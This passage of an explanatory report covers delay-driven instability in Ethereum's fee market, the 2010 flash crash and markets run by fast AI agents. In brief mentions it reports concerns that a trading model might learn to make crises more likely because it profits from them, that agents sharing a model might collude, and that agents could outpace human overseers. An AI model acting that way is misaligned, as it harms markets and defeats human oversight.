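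An e above 16 can occur when many users are willing to pay nearly the same amount. Leonardos, Monnot and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamical Analysis of the EIP-1559 Ethereum Fee Market*, give an example in which 3,000 transactions compete for each block, which holds at most 1,000 and has a target of 500. The users' maximum fees are spread evenly between 200 and 230. Exactly 500 transactions have a maximum fee of 225 or more, so 225 is the equilibrium fee. Raising the fee by 1% from there excludes 225 of the 500, so e is 45, and each block multiplies a small error by about −4.6. The table shows the rule applied from a fee of 224, just below the equilibrium.

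| Block | Base fee | Transactions included |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 224.0 | 600 |
| 2 | 229.6 | 40 |
| 3 | 203.2 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 228.6 | 140 |
| 5 | 208.0 | 1,000 |
| 6 | 234.1 | 0 |
| 7 | 204.8 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 230.4 | 0 |

The fee stays within 10% of the equilibrium while the blocks swing between empty and full, so the market looks calm to anyone watching only the price. Leonardos and colleagues proved that, with constant demand, the fee always ends up within 12.5% of the equilibrium, but it may never settle on one value. Using the theorem of Li and Yorke that also established chaos in routing, they showed that for any adjustment size there is a set of users for which the fee is chaotic. Chaos becomes more likely as demand grows or as users' maximum fees move closer together.

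### Average use near the target

Ethereum's fees can behave chaotically while the average block size stays close to its target. Leonardos, Reijsbergen and colleagues (2022) proved in *Optimality Despite Chaos in Fee Markets* that the long-run average under Ethereum's fee rule lies between the target and about 6.3% above it, whatever users are willing to pay.

The overshoot occurs because equal percentage increases and decreases don't cancel. A full block multiplies the fee by 1.125 and an empty one by 0.875, so one of each lowers the fee by about 1.6%. If blocks were always either full or empty, 53.1% of them would have to be full to keep the fee from drifting down, so blocks would average 6.3% above the target. An exponential version of the rule, which would divide the fee by 1.125 after an empty block, would meet the target exactly on average. In simulations, this version made the swings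 smoother but did not eliminate them.

Blockchain records fit the predicted range. Blocks averaged about 2.9% above the target from the launch until September 2022, when Ethereum replaced its original method of choosing who assembles the next block, and about 2.0% afterwards. This overshoot does not prove that the fee was chaotic, because any variation in block size produces one, including variation caused by changing demand. By the same multiplication argument, these averages correspond to blocks that typically deviated from the target by about 68% before the change and about 57% after it.

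Leonardos and colleagues suggest that blocks became more even because the new method produces them at regular intervals. Under the old method, the time between blocks was random, and more transactions were waiting after a long gap, regardless of the fee rule. If that explanation is right, some of the variation in the early data came from timing rather than from the fee.

The early data are nevertheless close to what the theory predicted before the launch. Reijsbergen, Sridhar and colleagues (2021), in *Transaction Fees on a Honeymoon*, studied blocks from August 2021. Over one 450-block period of fairly stable demand, the base fee stayed between 25 and 35 gwei, while blocks ranged from empty to full. About 24% of all blocks after the launch were more than 95% full.

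The same adjustment was too slow for sudden rushes. On 14 August 2021, probably because of a sale of digital collectibles, the average price users offered jumped from 41 gwei to 1,360 within two blocks. A base fee of 40 gwei would need 30 full blocks, or more than six minutes, to rise that far. Meanwhile, users competed by offering tips, as they had in the old auction, and one miner earned more than 45 ether from a single block, compared with about 2 from an ordinary one.

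Reijsbergen and colleagues proposed an adjustment rate that varies. If the last eight blocks averaged less than a quarter or more than three quarters of the maximum size, the rate rises by 0.025. Otherwise it falls by 5%. The fee therefore adjusts quickly when it is far from equilibrium and gently when it is close. In their simulations of the full period, the share of nearly full blocks fell from 23% to 5%, while halving the fixed rate reduced it only to 19%. These results depend on assumptions about what users would have paid, because the blockchain does not record offers too low to enter a block.

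Ethereum has not adopted this remedy. Its base fee still changes by at most an eighth per block, according to *The Economic Security of Exponential EIP-1559* (Berger, Felten and Fritsch, October 2026). A separate fee, for data that Ethereum stores in units called blobs, uses a close approximation of the exponential version. Ethereum also plans to meter, separately from other gas, growth in the data that the network must keep.

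Some newer blockchains adjust fees on more than one time scale. Berger and colleagues give an example similar to the settings of Robinhood Chain, with targets of 60 million and 10 million gas per second. Running at the maximum of 192 million raises the fee by 20% in a second. Steady use of 11 million, 10% above the lower target, multiplies it by about 2.7 over ten days. The network can react quickly to overload and slowly to gradual growth, which causes little harm from one second to the next.

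Overload can make information older. Berger and colleagues note that when usage is too high, nodes with weak hardware fall behind, sometimes by many seconds. Users who rely on those nodes then act on an outdated view of the network, and their transactions fail more often. Berger and colleagues' method for choosing an adjustment rate makes it prohibitively expensive to keep usage above a safe level for a long time, whatever the pattern of use, but it doesn't address oscillation.

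Ethereum's rule provides unusually good evidence about instability because the formula and all the blocks are public, and researchers predicted the swings before the launch. But researchers can't observe demand directly, so they can't say how much of the variation in any period came from the rule and how much from changes in users' needs.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Researchers know much less about the rules that traders follow in financial markets. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell by nearly 1,000 points in minutes and then recovered, according to FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*. Two American regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), investigated the crash together. Their staffs published preliminary findings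 on 18 May and final findings on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

In *Crash Cart*, a statement on the final report, the CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". Bad economic news from Europe had made traders nervous all day, trading volume was high and prices were volatile. By mid-afternoon, sellers were struggling to find buyers. An institutional firm then used an algorithm to sell 75,000 futures contracts worth more than $4 billion. Arbitrageurs carried the disruption to other markets within minutes.

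FOW reported that the preliminary findings described a firm that only sold between 2:32 and 2:51 pm. If this was the same seller, it sold about 3,900 contracts a minute on average. About 250 firms traded the same type of contract between 2 and 3 pm.

The final report's executive summary, which Misunderstood Finance's *SEC CFTC issues report on May 6 2010* (2010) reprints in part, warns that automated selling can cause extreme price movements in a stressed market, especially if the algorithm ignores prices. It adds that such selling programs can interact with other trading algorithms and quickly erode liquidity, a market's capacity to absorb orders without large price changes. High trading volume is therefore not a reliable sign of liquidity.

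Suppose a program sells 10% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and each contract it sells leads to 15 contracts of trading as fast traders pass it among themselves. If volume rises by 1,000 contracts, the program sells an extra 100 in the next minute. Those lead to another 1,500 contracts of trading, so the program sells even more the minute after. Volume keeps growing even though no new buyers have arrived. This is runaway growth rather than oscillation. Volume would grow even if the program saw it immediately, and the delay only affects how fast.

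Explanations of the crash differ mainly in whether they emphasise the large sale, the shortage of buyers that preceded it, or the connections between markets. The linked-markets model of Hogg and colleagues shows how these causes could work together. If buyers withdraw, each market corrects its price more slowly, and links between markets that were harmless earlier in the day can become destabilising. Finextra's *Flash in the pan?* notes that the final report examined how the selling pressure led important participants to withdraw and liquidity to disappear, which left some securities trading at absurd prices.

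None of this shows that old information caused the crash. Late trade confirmations, as in the model of Clack and colleagues, could have contributed, but showing this would require data on individual firms, including each program's record of its holdings when it placed its orders.

The SEC had introduced circuit breakers by the time the final report appeared, according to Can Turtles Fly's *Flash Crash report released* (2010). A circuit breaker briefly stops trading after a large price change. In the example of two market-making programs, a pause after the first forced sale would end the cycle, because the confirmations would arrive, both programs would record holdings within their limits, and neither would need to sell. But a pause does not reduce the amount a large seller still wants to sell, and a pause in only one market can send traders to markets that are still open.

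### Causes and frequency

In the ARPANET, weakening the nodes' response to load made routes steadier, even though averaging each load estimate with earlier ones made the nodes' information older on average. Ethereum's fee lags by one block whether demand is calm or erratic, so the delay alone can't explain when the swings occur. Both cases confirm that the mechanism operates outside models and laboratories, and both agree with the PARC equation, in which the critical delay depends on how strongly agents respond. Neither shows that delay is enough to cause instability on its own.

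These cases also don't show how common the problem is. Khanna and Zinky described oscillations that their company had a reason to fix, and regulators examined the flash crash because it was so large. A company whose programs switch back and forth between two suppliers has little reason to publish this, and might not notice it if it looked only at averages. To estimate the problem's frequency, researchers would need detailed records from a sample of systems that they had chosen without knowing whether those systems had failed.

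## Markets run by fast AI agents

In 1992, Waldspurger and colleagues described Spawn, a market that sold only idle computer time. They gave two reasons to doubt that a market among programs would be as steady as one among people. Human economies may owe some of their stability to the variety of people's opinions, and computers decide orders of magnitude faster than people. AI agents, programs that use advanced models to pursue a goal on their own, could bring the same two differences into markets for ordinary goods and services.

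### How far agents already trade

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, imagine two people whose assistants try to book the same holiday accommodation for the same date. The assistants bid against each other, and one may give way in return for a payment, which it can spend on something its user wants more. Tomašev and colleagues expect users to prefer assistants that bargain faster and faster. They call the result high-frequency negotiation, by analogy with high-frequency trading on stock exchanges.

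Such markets are still at an early stage. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025) noted that autonomous AI trading models did not yet appear to be widely deployed, although trading firms already used older techniques, such as decision trees, to improve their predictions. That November Oezcan (2025), who works for the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial regulators, described the adoption of AI in finance as "not yet transformational".

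Adoption of AI agents has since grown. A news report carried by the exchange operator Euronext cites a survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance in which 52% of finance firms were already using them. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said that trading firms mostly gave agents lower-risk operational tasks and that agents in commerce typically recommended products. The survey is therefore weak evidence of how often agents trade with each other. According to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026), the committee expected the risks to increase, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and financial markets.

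Any forecast for markets in which agents do most of the buying and selling must therefore rely on models, experiments and older automated systems.

### Decisions that outpace information

In the PARC model, stability depends on the information delay multiplied by the reconsideration rate. In the worked example, the population starts to oscillate when this product exceeds about 0.57. If agents review their choices once a second, the population stays stable with information up to about 0.57 seconds old, but if they review them a hundred times a second, the limit falls to about 5.7 milliseconds. Faster decisions make the population less stable if the information delay stays the same, while shorter delays make it more stable. If decisions and information both become ten times as fast, stability doesn't change, but any oscillations are ten times as fast.

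The longest delays matter more than the usual ones. Eurex normally processes an order within 0.35 milliseconds. If that were the whole delay, agents like those in the example could review about 1,600 times a second without oscillating. The limit falls to about 160 reviews a second when processing takes ten times as long, and to about 8 when it takes 200 times as long. Agents that review a hundred times a second would be stable almost all the time but become unstable when the exchange was at its slowest. The payoffs in the example are invented, so the limits for a real market would differ, but they would still fall tenfold when the delay grew tenfold.

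An agent's information also gets older while the agent thinks. Suppose an agent reads the prices, takes two seconds to decide, acts, and immediately reads the prices again. Its information is at least two seconds old when it acts, and it reviews once every two seconds, so the delay multiplied by the review rate is at least 1, well above 0.57. A model that thinks ten times as fast doesn't change this, because the delay and the time between reviews shrink together.

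Pausing between decisions would help, but the pauses might have to be long. The figure of 0.57 assumes that agents review at random moments. If each agent reviews at regular intervals, with the agents' reviews staggered, the same calculation gives a limit of only about 0.16, because regular timing spreads the agents' reactions over a shorter period. An agent that takes two seconds to decide would then have to wait another ten before checking prices again, and few agents would choose to wait in a market that rewards the fastest offer.

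When fast agents oscillate, people can't intervene in time. Near the instability threshold, agents that review a hundred times a second complete about 50 swings per second. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that competition forces trading programs to act much faster than their human overseers, and expect more instability as fast agents spread.

Fast trading can also steady a market. Hogg and colleagues note that prices return to equilibrium sooner when trading costs are negligible and traders are confident of a good's value, because traders then exploit any deviation at once. In their model of linked markets, doubling the rate at which each market corrects its own price raises the number of markets that can be stable together from 31 to 61. The limit stays at 31 if agents also pass price rises from one market to another twice as fast.

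### Shared models and shared data

Hammond and colleagues expect many agents to run on a few similar models, because only well-funded developers can afford to build the most advanced ones. Developers also train their models on overlapping data, and increasingly on text generated by other models. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge an opposing trend, as new developers have recently built leading models more cheaply.

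In the PARC model, uncertainty stabilizes a population less when agents make similar errors, because errors that all agents share don't cancel. In the worked example, an uncertainty of 0.75 keeps the population stable however old its information is, if the agents' errors are independent. If half the variance of the errors is common to all agents, the part that differs between them is equivalent to an uncertainty of 0.53, and the critical delay is about 2.1 review times. If 90% is common, the equivalent uncertainty is 0.24 and the critical delay falls to about 0.53 review times, so most of the stabilizing effect is lost even though each agent is as uncertain as before.

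Experiments with language models only partly support this argument. In a study by Ezaki and colleagues, copies of one model crowded onto the same road, but copies of two other models did so less or not at all. Agents that share a model can herd, but whether they do also depends on how the model reasons and what information it receives.

The Bank of England describes a financial version of this problem. Firms that rely on the same models or data may take similar positions, often with borrowed money. When prices fall, they may all have to sell at once, which makes prices fall further. FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach* reports Breeden's warning that agents that respond similarly to the same triggers "could amplify volatility in stress". This is a runaway process, as in the flash crash, rather than an oscillation. Fresher information would help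 with delayed overreaction but would not stop firms from having to sell.

Better agents don't necessarily make a market more stable. In the PARC model, more accurate estimates shorten the critical delay, beyond which the system becomes unstable. In a 2024 speech cited by the Bank of England, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, suggested that a market full of autonomous AI traders might use information more efficiently but be less resilient to shocks. Patzelt and Pawelzik's simulated markets behaved similarly, with calm on most days but rare, extreme jumps.

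### Links between agents and markets

Agents that can easily find and pay each other also connect markets. Tomašev and colleagues point to new communication standards, such as Agent2Agent and the Model Context Protocol, that let agents from different developers work together and use the same tools. They expect an agent economy to emerge by accident, with so few barriers to the human economy that a crash in one could spread to the other. Hammond and colleagues add that a gradual increase in connections can suddenly change a whole network, and that one developer's update could accidentally connect or disconnect a vast number of agents.

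The model of linked markets supports this concern if agents spread price rises from one market to the next and the links don't weaken as more markets join. AI agents can follow far more markets than a person can, which removes one reason for links to weaken. But their limited money could still weaken the links, and any arbitrage between markets would steady prices.

Agents in a market are also linked, less visibly, if they depend on the same suppliers. The Financial Stability Board (2025) warned that financial firms rely on a few critical providers, which may be hard to replace. According to The Corporate Law Journal's *FPC's April Warning*, the three largest cloud companies provide 73% of the AI infrastructure that financial firms use. An outage at one of them could remove many buyers and sellers at once, though it would not cause an oscillation.

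The historical evidence for these dangers is weaker than some accounts suggest. Tomašev and colleagues say that trading algorithms triggered the 2010 flash crash. Hammond and colleagues cite more recent studies, which concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by exploiting temporary imbalances. Writing in early 2025, Hammond and colleagues also knew of no chaotic behaviour in the most advanced AI systems. Ezaki and colleagues have since observed language-model agents oscillating, but their experiment ran for 60 rounds and did not include a market.

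### What capable agents could do

Agents that understand their situation might avoid these problems without outside help. Prediction can cancel the effect of a delay, but only if each agent has an accurate model of the others. Copies of the same AI model may have an advantage here, since each could predict the others by working out what it would do in their place. Hammond and colleagues treat it as an open question whether agents trained on similar data reason about each other better, and point out that such agents might also collude better. The copies in Ezaki and colleagues' experiment apparently did not use this advantage.

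Choosing at random takes less insight. If the 50 agents in that experiment had each tossed a coin, the average journey would have taken 60.8 minutes instead of 96. Groups of 20 would have averaged 62 minutes with coin tosses, which is what the human groups achieved. Agents would have no reason to abandon this rule, because yesterday's traffic contains no useful information about today's if everyone else is choosing at random. But an even chance is right only when the roads are identical. If one resource has more capacity than another, the agents must learn the right probabilities from the same delayed reports and adjust them in small steps.

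Agents could also contract for resources in advance. Waldspurger and colleagues mention that, before Spawn, people used a manual "futures market" to divide up time on a PDP-1, a computer that served one user at a time. If the farmers in the cobweb model could sell their crops before planting, they would plant for the agreed price instead of last season's, so a bad harvest would affect one season without starting a cycle. But Hogg and colleagues warned that traders may poorly understand complicated contracts, citing the losses that Orange County, California, made on derivatives. Such contracts also create new links between markets. Hogg and colleagues added that funds that trade with borrowed money may have to cover a loss in one market by trading in an unrelated one.

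Reserves of cash or goods let an agent wait out a price swing instead of selling at a bad price. They steady a market when agents use them to ignore short-term price changes, but can destabilise it when agents use them to chase every low price. Roozbehani and colleagues, for example, concluded that batteries could destabilise the electricity grid because they make demand more responsive to price. Reserves also cost money. If agents with small reserves earn more while the market is calm, reward-based selection will favour them until a crisis makes larger reserves useful.

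The most convincing counter-argument is that agents can profit from swings. An agent with current information can buy when old information makes others sell, which reduces the swing. In the worked example, a population is stable at any delay if at least 35% of its agents have current information. Hogg and Huberman showed that agents can reach a stabilising mixture of strategies simply by adopting the strategies that earn more.

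Selecting for profit does not always stabilise a market. In the price wars that Kephart and colleagues simulated, the most profitable strategy caused the cycle. The Bank of England worries that a trading model might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act to make one more likely. Even when selection stabilises a market, the mix of strategies can drift until instability returns, as in Youssefmir and Huberman's simulations. This suggests that capable agents would create long calm periods with occasional bursts of instability.

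AI may also make investors' holdings less alike. The Bank of England repeats a Financial Stability Board suggestion that investment managers could use AI to tailor each client's portfolio, which would reduce correlations between investments. Youssefmir and Huberman's model supports this idea, because agents with strong and varied preferences hardly reacted to small price changes. The effect would be weaker if a few AI models chose all the portfolios.

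### Limiting how fast agents respond

Hammond and colleagues suggest that, for the most important systems, regulators might have to limit the size and frequency of agents' learning updates, require developers to stagger model updates, and limit the number of interacting agents, either directly or through charges like those on congested roads. Each safeguard would change a different part of the feedback between prices and agents' decisions.

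The evidence best supports slowing agents' responses. Fischer and Vöcking proved that traffic settles if agents switch routes slowly enough for the age of their information, and the ARPANET became steadier after engineers limited how far a link's cost could change at each update. Staggering model updates also makes sense. The mix of strategies in a market normally changes gradually, but an update to a widely used model could push the mix into an unstable region overnight. There is less reason to limit the number of agents, since the critical delay in the PARC equation doesn't depend on their number and chance disturbs the mix of strategies more quickly in a small population.

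Slow agents take longer to respond when conditions really change, as Ethereum's fee did during sudden rushes. An agent can also gain by breaking the limit while the others obey it. An exchange can enforce a limit on orders by counting them, but it can't see how often an agent reconsiders.

### Trading in batches

In 2015, the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions, in which an exchange collects orders for a fraction of a second and then fills them together at a single price, instead of handling them one by one. They wanted to end the race among trading firms to be slightly faster than their rivals. Batching offers could also help in markets like Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, where agents tended to accept the first offer they received. If all offers arrived together, sellers would gain nothing by answering first, although the agents might then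 choose the offer at the top of the list.

Whether batch auctions prevent oscillations depends on what agents submit. In market B of the cobweb example, sellers chose their output based on the last price, which went from 12 to 7 to 14.5. If sellers in a batch auction did the same, the price would swing the same way, and more frequent auctions would make it swing faster. If each seller stated how much it would sell at every price, the auction would reach the balanced price of 10 immediately. This works only for goods that sellers can supply right away, since a farmer can't plant a crop after the auction and deliver it immediately.

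Batches also can't prevent instability unrelated to information. Spawn's auctions similarly collected sealed bids and chose a winner only when the current time slice was about to end. With three bidders, the price still never settled, because each winner had to save up again before it could compete. Batching makes traders wait for the next auction, and a trader who buys on one exchange and sells on another takes a risk if the two hold their auctions at different times.

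### Requiring different models

Hammond and colleagues list greater diversity among agents and their underlying models as a possible protection against correlated failures. Requiring such diversity by law would go further. Ezaki and colleagues found that giving different agents different information shortened journeys, which supports the general idea, as do the PARC group's mixtures of strategies.

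The number of models can overstate the diversity of a market. Suppose that three models have market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%. If copies of a model make identical errors and different models err independently, the errors cancel only as well as they would among about 2.6 independent agents, even if there are millions of copies. The figure would be lower if the developers used overlapping training data. Regulators would therefore have to measure how similarly agents behave. Insurance Journal's *AI’s Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025) quotes the Financial Stability Board's warning that market correlations are particularly hard to monitor, partly because data are limited.

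A diversity rule would also force some firms to use a model they consider worse. It might not prevent shortages either, since mixing models increased overload in Johnson's experiment when the resource was scarce.

### Reserves and separate currencies

Regulators already require banks to hold reserves against losses, and could extend this approach to firms whose agents trade. This would remove the competitive advantage of holding too little. It would also support the Bank of England's aim of preventing forced sales, but it would tie up money that firms could use elsewhere. The requirement could cause forced sales if every firm had to rebuild its reserves as soon as prices fell, so firms would need permission to use them in a crisis.

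Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents their own currencies, with controls on exchanging them for ordinary money. This would weaken the links through which a crash could spread, though it would not calm trading among the agents. The model of linked markets implies that partial separation may be enough. Suppose 20 agent markets and 20 human markets each correct their own prices at a rate of 3, and every pair of markets is linked with a strength of 0.1. The 40 markets are unstable together, although each group would be stable alone. Weakening the links between the two groups to just under 0.055 restores stability.

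Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that an agent economy with no connection to the human one would be useless. They also note that nobody controls the barrier alone, so building one requires many parties to cooperate. Every exchange between the currencies would involve some cost or delay, which users would have a reason to avoid.

### Halting trade

Breeden said that the Bank of England was considering market-wide circuit breakers or "kill switches" that could stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. Hammond and colleagues also propose pauses, or a return to agents' earlier strategies, when a system moves outside set limits. Tomašev and colleagues want AI overseers to monitor trading, freeze faulty agents and hold suspicious transactions, leaving the most difficult cases to people. Their system would depend on records that nobody can alter.

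A trading halt would end the cycle of forced sales between Clack and colleagues' two market makers, but it wouldn't change how the agents behave afterwards. If they respond too strongly for the age of their information, the oscillation will start again when trading resumes, unless people correct the fault during the halt.

Halts also have risks. Switching off a model that many buyers use removes those buyers just when sellers need them, and a market-wide switch spreads a problem in one market to all the others. An overseer that watches only prices could miss an oscillation. On Ethereum, for example, the fee can stay within 10% of its equilibrium while blocks alternate between full and empty. Even fast overseers depend on delayed information. In the simulations in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, an institution that reacted late helped cause oscillations.

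### Testing before deployment

Tomašev and colleagues recommend that firms, researchers and regulators run small agent economies under supervision, for example to manage energy on a university campus, a city's delivery vehicles or water for farms. A campus pilot could test the effect of delay, which the language-model experiments have not done, by varying the age of the prices that agents see and how often they may respond. The Bank of England has started with simulations, and Reuters' *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that it is working with foreign counterparts to study how AI agents might affect trading, particularly through herding that could worsen sell-offs when markets are already under stress.
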